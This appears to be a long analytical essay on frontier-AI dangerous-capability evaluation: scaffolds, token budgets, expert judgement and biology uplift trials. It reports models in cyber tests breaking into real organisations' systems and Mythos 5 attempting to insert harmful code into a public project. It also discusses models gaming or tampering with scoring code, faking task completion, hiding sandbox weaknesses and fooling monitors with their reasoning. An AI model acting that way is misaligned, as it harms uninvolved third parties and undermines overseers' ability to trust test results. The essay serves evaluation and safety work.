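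Foreign testers may have to wait for access to new models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cited a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. Neither company had confirmed this, but UK AISI's director wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1 when it was released. The institute later tested Mythos 5.2 before release, so the exclusion wasn't permanent.

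### What secrecy costs the developer

Developers need more than test results. When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6, restrictions on information limited its understanding of attackers and left it less sure how a model's abilities translate into real-world risk. This uncertainty was one reason it doubted it could rule out the higher biological threshold.

Even with better tests, it is hard to establish how much risk an AI model's abilities create. Anthropic uses a probabilistic model to estimate real-world risk from trial results. Any such model needs assumptions about how many groups are trying to make a weapon, what they can already do and where they fail. Researchers can study where novices fail by observing volunteers in a laboratory, but they can't run such trials on state weapons programmes. Governments have the best information about those programmes, so the developer has to guess at these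 assumptions for its highest threshold.

A wrong guess could make a test too strict or too lenient, and the company might never find out. When Anthropic revised the warning level in its virology trial, someone who knew where state programmes get stuck might have chosen a different number or measured something else.

Anthropic leaves nuclear and radiological testing to the NNSA, so it can't tell whether a new model version has become more dangerous in those fields until the agency tests it.

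Some of the developer's own staff could get security clearances, although there may not be enough cleared people. Cleared staff could guide the choice of tests, but they couldn't always explain their choices to colleagues. At Anthropic, those colleagues would include the Alignment Stress Testing team, which is supposed to criticise the assessment but would have to accept some of it on trust.

Another option is to apply the method behind the nuclear classifier to the threat model. A developer's uncleared staff, with help from an AI model, could write several dozen attack scenarios from public sources. Cleared experts could then sort them into more and less worrying groups without giving reasons, and warn in general terms if something important was missing. The sorting might take a few days, much less than a year of red teaming. The developer would still not know why one scenario mattered more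 than another, but it could stop building tests for the wrong ones.

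## What can go wrong when AI builds and runs the tests?

A setting in the test harness can change how dangerous a model appears, even though building the harness can look like neutral engineering that leaves experts to decide what is dangerous. A faulty set-up can also let a model attack real companies. Harness code seemed easy to hand to AI because it holds few secrets and usually fails visibly, but there is a conflict of interest when the model that repairs the harness is the one being tested.

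### How engineering choices change a score

Researchers often call the prompts, tools and control software around a model its scaffold. Opus 4.6's result on a task that involved speeding up code more than doubled when Anthropic gave it an experimental scaffold, and this complicated a safety decision. One of Anthropic's thresholds at the time was whether a model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company. None of the 16 employees Anthropic surveyed believed Opus 4.6 could, even with the scaffolds they expected soon, though some thought it would come close with a sufficiently powerful one. Anthropic therefore had to judge what people might build around the model as well as the model itself.

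The scaffold can also change how two developers' models compare. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, Anthropic measured OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex at 57.5% in the scaffold it used for all the models and at 64.7% in OpenAI's own. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 65.4% in the common scaffold, so the OpenAI model trailed it by 7.9 points when both used that scaffold and by 0.7 points when the OpenAI model used OpenAI's.

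Another choice is how long the model may work. Opus 4.6 scored 55.1% on the same test at its lowest effort setting, ten points below its score at the highest. But on MCP-Atlas, another of Anthropic's tests, it scored slightly higher at the second-highest setting (62.7%) than at the highest (59.5%). An engineer who tried only one setting would have understated the model's ability on at least one of these tests.

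In cyber tests the main limit is usually a budget of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Choosing that limit is partly a judgement about hazard, because it involves an assumption about the attacker's resources. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million tokens cost $2 and a developer gives a model 30 attempts at each of 100 challenges. The test costs $60,000 at 10 million tokens per attempt and $600,000 at 100 million. An engineer with a fixed budget has good reason to choose the lower limit. But an attacker who needs to break into only one company can buy a 100-million-token attempt for $200, which most criminals can afford.

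Someone who has studied criminal groups can estimate what they would spend, how long they would wait and how many failed attempts they could risk. An engineer usually can't, and will probably set whatever limit fits the schedule. An AI agent told to keep costs down would do the same, and people might not notice because the limit is one number in a configuration file.

A team can reduce the problem by running a few challenges at several limits to see where the scores stop rising. AI tools can run these tests, and a domain expert can then say which limit matches the attacker in the threat model. Even when scores stop rising, they may understate what the model can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models larger token budgets and let them resubmit answers, but found only weak gains on HealthBench, a test of medical questions. The researchers couldn't tell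 whether the models lacked the knowledge, the AI marker had stopped distinguishing between answers, or the scaffold didn't suit the task. They used one simple scaffold throughout and described their results as a conservative lower bound.

Instead of relying on absolute scores, developers can compare a new model with one they have already assessed, as Anthropic did for Opus 5.5. This works if the models stay in the same order when the scaffold changes. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, which found that changing the scaffold made absolute scores harder to predict but left the ranking stable.

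In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), one scaffold split the work into parts and then combined the results. On identical questions about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), it raised some models' scores and lowered others', with a spread of 35.6 percentage points. These tests measured good behaviour, not ability, so the finding may not apply to dangerous capabilities. A developer could find out by running the old and new models in two different scaffolds and checking whether they rank in the same order in both.

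### Tests that reached real organisations

A scaffold that is too weak makes a test's score misleading, and poor containment can let the test harm people who have nothing to do with it. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cyber test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

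All six runs used capture-the-flag challenges from Irregular, an outside company that builds cyber tests. The prompt told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet. In one challenge, the invented target company shared its name with a real website. The models generally treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise. In the case with the most serious impact, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed anything.

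Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Anthropic had generally checked only a sample of transcripts after the tests, apart from some high-risk ones that it monitored live. A random sample of 1% would have had a 94% chance (0.99^6) of missing all six. Testers who want to catch events this rare need software to check every run.

Days later, UK AISI disclosed an incident of its own. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran a challenge 122 times with seven models to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. In 10 of the runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 must therefore account for the other nine runs, out of its 43.

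The most serious action was an attempt to get harmful code into a public software project. A project maintainer rejected it, and AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within an hour, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. AISI acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

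Other testers searched their own records. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had also broken into a real website during a test built by Irregular, again because the site shared its name with a fictional company. METR (2026) said at the end of August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

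### Configuration errors and deliberate choices

The testers deliberately chose some of the conditions that made these incidents possible, and the rest were mistakes. Engineers can fix the mistakes, but changing the intended conditions may make the tests less realistic.

| Incident | Deliberate choices | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests with Irregular | Running models without the usual filters against hacking | Leaving the internet connected while telling the model it wasn't; not checking the connection beforehand |
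| UK AISI's test | Allowing internet access; switching off the developers' filters; not telling models to stay away from real people | Prompts that wrongly implied there was no permitted solution; no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran |

Turning off the filters is part of elicitation. AISI allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it and because the models needed to download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and admitted that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. A deliberate choice about the test setup can therefore become a mistake even if the setup stays the same.

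The boundary is less clear in Anthropic's case. The company attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with its partner. An unnamed source told Axios that the environments had internet access to make the tests realistic, and that the companies hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. If that is right, one company may have considered the connection a useful part of the tests while the other didn't know it existed.

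Neither Anthropic nor AISI blames an AI tool for the errors. Anthropic describes a misunderstanding between two organisations, and AISI doesn't say whether a person or an AI model wrote the faulty prompts. The incidents are therefore poor evidence that AI-built infrastructure is more dangerous than ordinary infrastructure. They mainly show that ordinary infrastructure can fail for months without anyone noticing.

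AI did contribute to an error in the investigation. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search the 141,006 transcripts quickly, and the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident in those runs, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

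In July, Anthropic had said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. Its September report concluded instead that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a way that let them carry on. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model still took offensive actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

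Anthropic and AISI published a joint review of the AISI incident in October. According to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026), Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the run, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The models' behaviour clearly mattered, but Anthropic still thinks none of its own four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

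### What the testers changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the rules the company now sets for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. Cyber tests should run without internet access by default, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also confirm that the challenge can be solved, because models that can't reach the intended target tend to look for other routes. A monitor should watch each run and stop it if the model goes outside the permitted scope.

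The prompt should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, such as "You have no internet access". If an engineer leaves a connection open by mistake, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

Engineers can do most of this work, with help from AI. Software can check for an open connection in seconds. Deciding whether a test needs the internet is harder, because someone has to weigh what the test would lose without it. A penetration tester would know whether the attacker in the threat model depends on being online, or whether a local copy of the usual tools would do. AISI will now require a justification for internet access each time instead of allowing it by default.

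Penetration testers also have to read the prompt, because they know how an attacker would approach the network and can judge whether the wording hides the permitted route. Inspect Cyber's check that a task is solvable wouldn't have caught AISI's faulty prompts if that route existed and the instructions merely led the model to conclude that it didn't.

How well a monitor works depends heavily on what it reads. In tests on the incident transcripts, Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Another set, designed to read models' written reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor accepted the reasoning's claim that nothing was real. Luo and colleagues had the same problem with an AI judge that accepted earlier agents' excuses. A monitor should give more weight to what a model did than to its explanation.

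### A model that debugs its own test

When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6, its staff used the model extensively, through the coding tool Claude Code, to debug the evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic itself warned that a misaligned model, meaning one with aims its developer didn't intend, could influence the system that measures its abilities. It also warned that busy teams might accept code changes they didn't fully understand.

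Anthropic thought the risk wasn't significant in this case because models trained with its current methods were unlikely to have dangerous and coherent aims of their own, and because it had found no evidence of such aims in Opus 4.6.

The second reason is partly circular. If Opus 4.6 helped to repair the software that ran the tests and to analyse the results, some of the evidence about the model may depend on its own work. A model that could hide a fault in a dangerous-capability test might also be able to hide one in a test of its honesty. Anthropic had other evidence, including reports from staff who used the model and tests by outside organisations, so the argument still has some support. But it would be stronger if Anthropic had said which tests the model had worked on.

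METR's criticism concerned the wider case that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage anything. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. However, it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments, and it raised the problem of evaluation awareness, in which a model detects that it is being tested. METR gave the same overall verdict on a revised version of the report, but said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. Anthropic didn't have this evidence when it let the model work on its own tests before release.

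The fourth incident weakens the claim that Anthropic had found no evidence. In January 2026, a month before the release, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems during one of the misconfigured tests. Anthropic learned of this only in August, when it went back to the transcripts. It found no sign that a model had pursued aims beyond its task in any of the four incidents, so the statement in the system card may still be true. But Anthropic made that statement without knowing about one of the most worrying things the model had done. In September, it also acknowledged that its pre-release checks hadn't shown that any of its models were misaligned to this degree.

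Both of Anthropic's reasons deal with a model that has plans of its own. A more likely problem is a model that tries too hard to make a task look finished. Some AI agents that built cyber tests for Luo and colleagues replaced the real program with an imitation because it was too complicated. An agent that repairs a harness might take a similar shortcut. If a tool keeps crashing during a test and an engineer asks the agent to stop the crashes, the agent could fix the tool or add a few lines that record each crash as a wrong answer. The runs finish cleanly either way, but the second change lowers the tested model's score.

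People are less likely to look for a fault that lowers scores than for one that raises them. Engineers investigate a surprisingly high score because it might trigger expensive safeguards, but a low score reassures them when they want to release the model.

Anthropic's research suggests that such habits might come from training environments that are open to cheating. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real environments with this flaw, and in later simulations the model was willing to tamper with the code that scored it. Anthropic's released models didn't misbehave to the same degree, which the company credits partly to its effort to remove flawed environments. That effort was incomplete when Opus 4.6 came out. Anthropic froze its training environments for about a month in April 2026 and flagged more than 10% of them for faults ranging from broken tasks to opportunities for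 cheating.

Some of Anthropic's later measures indirectly address the worry about Opus 4.6. By August, the company was monitoring its internal coding agents and automatically reviewing changes to infrastructure code before engineers adopted them. Both measures would make it harder for a model to slip a harmful change into a harness. But in its August post, Anthropic admitted that its security work before July had overlooked evaluations. It did not revisit models debugging their own tests or say how often automatic review catches a change that alters a score without breaking anything.

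### Checking tests that AI has built

Five kinds of checks could catch a faulty or manipulated harness. Engineers can do most of the checking, but domain experts are needed at a few points.

| Check | Work for engineers | Work for domain experts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using another developer's model as the builder | Supervising the model and reviewing its changes | None, unless the code contains hazardous material | Mistakes that several developers' models make |
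| Running tasks with known answers | Repeating them after each change to the code | Agreeing the answers once | Faults that affect only other tasks |
| Independent reruns | Building a second harness and comparing scores | Marking free-text answers | Faults in a component that both teams use |
| Human review of scoring code | Reading the code | Reading the rubrics and marking instructions | Faults that a reviewer wrongly dismisses |
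| A separate critique team | Inspecting logs and repeating some runs | Asking whether the test still represents the attacker | Anything missing from the material it receives |

#### Another developer's model

A model from another company has no obvious reason to help the tested model pass, but it may have the same faults. AISI found that models from more than one company carried out unauthorised attacks in simulated tests. Developers may also be unwilling to show a competitor's model the details of an unreleased system, and that model might refuse to work on cyber or biology code.

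An older model from the same developer would avoid those problems, but the two models might share flaws from similar training. A model that the developer downloads and runs on its own computers would protect confidentiality but may be less capable. Ordinary harness code needs only moderate skill, so a downloaded model is probably the best compromise there. The tested model could still help look for bugs if another model or a person made the changes.

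Anthropic recommends that testers ask the model being tested to look for weaknesses in its sandbox and then try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. This is sensible because the model may be better at finding those weaknesses than any other available model. Engineers can confirm and fix any hole it reports, but they learn less if it reports none, since the model might hide a hole so that it could escape later.

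#### Tasks with known answers

Testing the harness on cases with known results takes the least effort of any check and should be routine. Engineers can feed it correct solutions that should pass and empty answers that should fail, and rerun an older model whose score they know. If the results shift after an AI tool changes the code, they have found a problem before scoring the new model.

If a fault rejects 10% of correct answers at random, running 29 tasks with known correct solutions gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one rejection. Reaching the same chance takes 59 tasks for a 5% fault and 299 for a 1% fault. This is the same calculation that gives the number of answers experts must read to find a rare dangerous one. In cyber, software can run these tasks for little more than the cost of computing. In biology, experts must first agree on the correct solutions, but engineers can then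 use them after every change.

The calculation assumes that faults occur at random, but a slow tool might affect only attempts that last several hours, while the known solutions finish in a minute. The set should therefore include some long tasks. If deliberate manipulation is a concern, engineers should keep the tasks away from any model that works on the harness, because the model could leave those tasks alone and change the others.

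#### Independent reruns

A second team that builds its own harness may notice errors that the first team can't see. Even honest teams will get different scores from different scaffolds, so they need to agree beforehand how large a gap calls for an investigation. With a pass rate near 50%, each team needs about 200 independent attempts to reduce the standard error of the difference to five percentage points, and smaller reruns can detect only large faults.

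The two teams need independent equipment as well as separate employers. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in tests supplied by Irregular, and OpenAI had a very similar incident with the same supplier. If the two developers had compared their results and agreed, that would have shown little about whether the tests were properly sealed.

Outside teams often can't rerun a developer's tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the part of Anthropic's February report that METR reviewed relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites. Anthropic gave METR a draft internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. This helps an outsider judge the reasoning but not repeat the measurements. CAISI and UK AISI are better placed because they test models themselves, but they don't necessarily use the same tests. A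 developer could let them run its internal test suite on one model in each generation.

#### Human review of scoring code

Scoring code is usually much shorter than the rest of the harness, so a careful engineer can read all of it. The engineer should look especially at how it handles runs that crash or reach their time limit, because it can wrongly score an equipment failure as a failure by the model. If an AI marks the answers, the scoring code includes the AI's instructions and rubrics, and a domain expert should read those.

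People review warnings poorly when they see too many. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some warnings from its automatic monitors as false alarms, which left flawed training environments in use too long. The company had been producing new environments faster than it could check them. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. Evaluation teams could do something similar by requiring a written reason for each dismissal and having a second engineer check a sample of them.

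Time pressure would also undermine the review. If engineers finish the scoring code and have someone review it before the new model is ready, they won't have to approve AI-written repairs the night before a release. If the code changes after that review, they should rerun the tasks with known answers.

#### A separate critique team

A team like Anthropic's Alignment Stress Testing can spot weak arguments in an assessment, but if it receives only a written report, it has to assume the numbers are right. Outside reviewers face the same limit. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could also veto or redact the review, although it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

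Critics need access to the logs and enough computing power to repeat some of the runs. They also need engineers to check whether the harness worked as reported, and domain experts to judge whether the limits on time, money and tools still match those a real attacker would face. AI can search the logs for them, but someone should first check that it has the complete set.

Anthropic's agreement with METR on the four incidents lets METR do more than review a report. For an initial eight weeks, METR can see a wide range of transcripts and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement was useful even before the investigation started, because Anthropic staff assembling transcripts for METR found the runs that the AI search had missed.

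## What is left for experts when models outscore them?

Models now outscore experts on written biology tests. On the best-known example, the Virology Capabilities Test, expert virologists averaged 22.1% in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Such results weaken the usual argument for leaving hazard judgement to people, which is that experts know more about the hazard than the models do.

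### How the virology test works

SecureBio designed the test to measure the ability to give the practical advice that a virologist would normally get from a more experienced colleague. Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 virologists, with nearly six years of research experience on average, wrote more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who wrote them. Non-experts then tried to answer them with a web search, and SecureBio dropped any that they got right. It also left out a small amount of material that it considered too hazardous. The final test has 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

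SecureBio measured human performance by giving virologists questions on the methods they had named as their own strengths. The virologists had not helped write or review those questions, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. On the same questions, o3 outscored 94% of the virologists. The first model to beat the median virologist, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, came out in February 2024, more than a year before SecureBio published its results.

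Scores have continued to rise. In April 2026 SecureBio measured OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 52.0%, higher than any expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54% for that model, which OpenAI released to selected organisations in June. It also scored 68% on World-Class Bio, a set of open questions about things that only a handful of specialists know, and beat every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. Newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra, may well do better.

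### Experts, novices and models working alone

The UK government's private tests show a similar gap. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. On its open-ended biology questions, people with doctorates or equivalent experience averaged 38%, while the best models reached about 61%. On questions about fixing failed biology experiments, experts averaged 44% and the best models reached a little over 80%. AI judges marked the troubleshooting answers, so part of the evidence that models beat experts depends on other models' marking. The institute says it is still working on ways to validate such judges.

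In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices using several leading models with novices using only the internet. Across eight sets of biology tasks, access to the models raised average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. (The paper's figure of 4.16 times more accurate is a ratio of odds. The ratio of the percentages is about 3.4.) Four of the eight sets had scores from experts working without AI, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with about 22% for experts and 5.1% for novices without AI.

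Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a test of molecular biology methods, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices using AI scored 25.3% and experts scored 32.5%. Adding a novice seems to have lowered the model's score. If experts also lower it, a developer would get worse answers by letting an expert overrule the model.

Zhang and colleagues didn't include a group of experts using AI, so their study can't show how well such a group would do. Only ten people took its question-and-answer tests, including the virology one, and some participants in the study had tested AI models before. On one set of very hard academic questions, novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%, so the person sometimes helped. But the main result fits the other evidence, and it would now be hard to argue that an expert is needed because a model can't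 answer the questions.

### In the laboratory

A correct answer is only useful to an attacker who can act on it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory to work on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals and safety training but no protocols, and made them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

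Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety classifiers. The others had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from. Few people in either group completed the three central tasks, which was the study's main measure. With AI, 4 of 77 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 without it (6.6%).

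The trial had so few successes that, if AI had doubled the odds of success, it would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Other measures favoured AI. Participants with the models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. After seeing the results, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the trial is good evidence against a huge effect from mid-2025 models, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. Hong and colleagues warned against using the trial as a worst-case estimate, since models and users' skill with them are both improving.

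The trial also shows why test scores can mislead. In the task of joining pieces of DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than the others, but they asked for the right ones at similar rates. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer. Four in ten participants with AI never uploaded a picture to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos can show how to do something by hand.

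The UK AI Security Institute has reported stronger results for novices. In its own laboratory studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed, though the report gives no figures for these studies. Hong and colleagues looked for the same link between use and success in the cell-growing task and didn't find one. Even where there is a link, the reason may be that people who are doing well ask more questions.

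### When the user is already an expert

People with training may be a greater concern than novices, because they can spot a bad answer and ask a better question. Anthropic's two trials for Opus 4.6 tested people with doctorates or similar expertise, though only on written tasks.

In the virology trial, participants wrote a full protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Those using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical mistakes, too many to trigger Anthropic's warning. Anthropic reported significantly fewer critical mistakes in the groups with a model than in those without, so the model helped but left many problems unsolved. The trial is too crude to track small improvements. The group using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical mistakes, but it had four days for the task instead of three.

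The trial with the twenty molecular biologists better illustrates what expert judgement adds. The group with the model scored about twice as high as the group without it, but the expert graders who read the plans didn't broadly consider any of them highly creative or likely to succeed. The doubled score alone therefore did not meet the criterion Anthropic had set in advance. An autograder with a good rubric might have measured the doubling accurately, but deciding that the plans would probably fail took people who knew what such work involves.

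### What experts know and what they get wrong

SecureBio says its virology test "does not measure hazardousness per se", because it covers only standard methods that virologists use for beneficial research. A high score shows that a model can help with laboratory work, but not that it could identify which part of that work a particular attacker couldn't do, or predict whether that attacker would try the method.

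Experts who talk to the models at length still find weaknesses of this kind. Anthropic's red teamers found that Opus 4.6 was poor at telling valuable ideas from implausible ones, invented citations and agreed with its users too readily. A model with these faults would be a poor choice for ranking threats. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio's scientists concluded that it gave experts meaningful help but that people were still needed because its judgement and perspective were limited. That opinion deserves some caution because it comes from a few biologists assessing their own kind of work, but Anthropic's red teamers found much the same problem.

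However, experts have been poor at predicting model progress. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, researchers asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters when a model would match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The median answer was after 2030, but the researchers then found that models had already done it.

In a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, specialists and skilled forecasters overestimated how much AI would help. They predicted that 12% of people without AI and 27% of people with it would complete the central tasks. The trial's designers also expected novices to struggle with growing cells, because scientists usually learn it by working beside someone experienced, but more than half of the novices without AI managed it. The later tasks were much harder than expected. People with relevant expertise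 therefore underestimated what models could do on a test, overestimated how much they would help in a laboratory, and misjudged which steps would hold novices back.

The specialists in the forecasting study, whose judgement is supposed to correct the test scores, also thought the scores mattered a good deal. Their median estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if models gained several abilities, including the virology one, and fell back to 0.4% if developers also adopted safeguards and companies had to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

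Accountability is a separate argument for keeping people involved. An employer or regulator can ask an expert to explain a judgement, and the expert's reputation suffers if it was careless. This gives the expert a reason to be careful, although it doesn't make the judgement right. The argument applies much more strongly to the final decision than to the steps before it, because a chief executive who released a model on an AI's advice would still be responsible.

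### How much do experts disagree?

The virology scores are themselves evidence of disagreement. Each answer key records the consensus of a few virologists, and other virologists working in their own fields matched it on only 22.1% of questions. The scoring makes this look worse than it is. Zhang and colleagues explain that each question has between 4 and 10 statements, and the answer counts only if the person judges every one correctly. If someone agrees with the key on each statement with probability p, and a question has k statements, then roughly:

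score = p^k

With five statements, a typical expert's score of 22.1% means agreeing with the consensus on about 74% of individual statements, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 54% means agreeing on about 88%. This assumes that the statements are equally hard and independent, which they surely aren't, but it gives a fairer idea of the gap than the raw scores do.

SecureBio thinks models do well because their training data contains the views of many experts, so a model's answer is a little like a vote among specialists. This would explain why models beat individual experts on questions that the field has settled. It also suggests that models would lose this advantage when judging what today's attackers can't do, because nobody has written down a consensus on that and much of the relevant information is classified.

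Experts also disagree about the facts that a hazard judgement depends on. Most of those Anthropic surveyed thought hands-on, unwritten skill was important, but some thought people overstate it as a barrier. Someone who considers it a strong barrier will find the laboratory trial reassuring and discount the test scores, while someone who doesn't will give the scores more weight and find the trial less reassuring.

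When Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff about Opus 4.6, their estimates of how much it had raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Some of that spread must reflect their different jobs, but it is still a reason not to rely on a handful of opinions.

No similar figure seems to exist for how often biosecurity experts agree about danger. The nearest comparison is from law and finance, where two experts marking against a detailed rubric reached a kappa of only 0.589. Experts judging danger without a rubric could easily agree less. A developer could measure this by having two panels rate the same transcripts independently and comparing their ratings.

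### Why saturation creates more work for experts

A test can stop being useful for ruling out danger long before models get everything right. Anthropic set its threshold on the virology test at the experts' score of 22.1%. Models had passed that score before the test was published, so the test could never rule out danger from a leading model. With scores at 54%, it can still show that one model is better than another, but not whether either is safe.

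Anthropic turned to uplift trials and red teaming for Opus 4.6 because its tests had saturated in this way. Its tests of whether a model could do AI research also saturated, so its conclusion there depended mainly on the survey of 16 employees. Anthropic expected to need more expert judgement in that area in future.

Experts have to repeat that kind of work for each new model. When SecureBio's scientists explored GPT-5.5 by hand, three people with doctorates spent about 22 hours on it. That is not much time, but an uplift trial can take hundreds of hours.

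Developers can also respond by writing harder tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when the company's older tests of whether models behave safely with users became too easy, it built new ones from real conversations that its existing models had handled badly. This works because OpenAI has a huge supply of conversations. There is no such supply of real attempts to make biological weapons, and harder biology questions need rarer specialists to write them. World-Class Bio already covers knowledge that very few people have.

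Harder tests also make the answer key less certain. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers. When models were weaker, a tester could assume the key was right. Better models add to the experts' remaining work and make it harder, because someone now has to investigate each disagreement. If the specialists can't agree, only an experiment will settle it.

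### Which judgements can AI make?

Marking answers as right or wrong is the judgement developers can most safely give to AI, at least for questions the field has settled. Models agree with the expert consensus more often than individual experts do, so having one specialist check every answer could make the marking worse. Experts should still mark a random sample and look at cases where several models reject the answer key. AI marking wouldn't be safe for practical details like the DNA sequences that models got wrong in the laboratory trial. Software or an experiment should check those.

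AI and experts should share the work of judging whether a test question is relevant to harm. AI can sort questions into categories that experts have drawn up. On BioTIER, SecureBio's set of dangerous and harmless requests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk requests and answered 99% of the safe ones, and the best systems refuse more than 90% of the high-risk ones. Refusal is only a rough measure of judgment, because it also depends on the developer's policy. On BioSecBench-Refusal, however, leading models missed most of the hazards that specialists had hidden in the data, so people should draw up the categories and decide the borderline cases.

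For now, human experts should decide whether a correct answer would help an attacker, and they should have trial results in front of them when they do. Their forecasts of the laboratory trial were badly wrong, but they can use classified information and experience that no public model has, and nobody has shown that a model does better. A developer could test this by asking both models and experts to predict the result of the next uplift trial before it starts. If the models were repeatedly more accurate, there would be a strong case for giving them a share of this judgement.

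People should also decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, mainly because someone has to answer for the decision. AI can collect the evidence and argue against the company's preferred conclusion, which would be useful when a release date is close. For Opus 4.6, the scores alone and the experts who read the plans supported opposite conclusions, and Anthropic's officers had to decide how much weight to give each. A model could have drafted the argument for either side, but the officers would have had to explain a wrong decision.

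## How far can a small number of experts be stretched?

If human experts continue to decide what would help an attacker and whether a model has crossed a threshold, the number of models they can assess well depends on how many hours they can give and how many hours each assessment takes. Good figures for both are scarce. Nobody seems to have counted the biologists or penetration testers who could do this work, and developers seldom publish how long their experts spent on a model.

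### How many specialists are there?

Official statistics on biosecurity staff mostly count people who do jobs other than testing AI models. According to the national audit office (ANAO), Australia had 1,868 authorised biosecurity officers in December 2024, but they guard against pests and diseases arriving in cargo, luggage and mail. The Federal Select Agent Program (2025), which vets people who want to work with the most dangerous pathogens in the United States, publishes more relevant yearly figures, including the 18 people to whom it denied access in 2024. But someone it approves may be able to handle a dangerous organism safely without knowing what obstacles an attacker would face. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Biotech Capability Questions*, RAND researchers ask forecasters how many people will graduate with virology doctorates, so even the number of new virologists has to be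 estimated.

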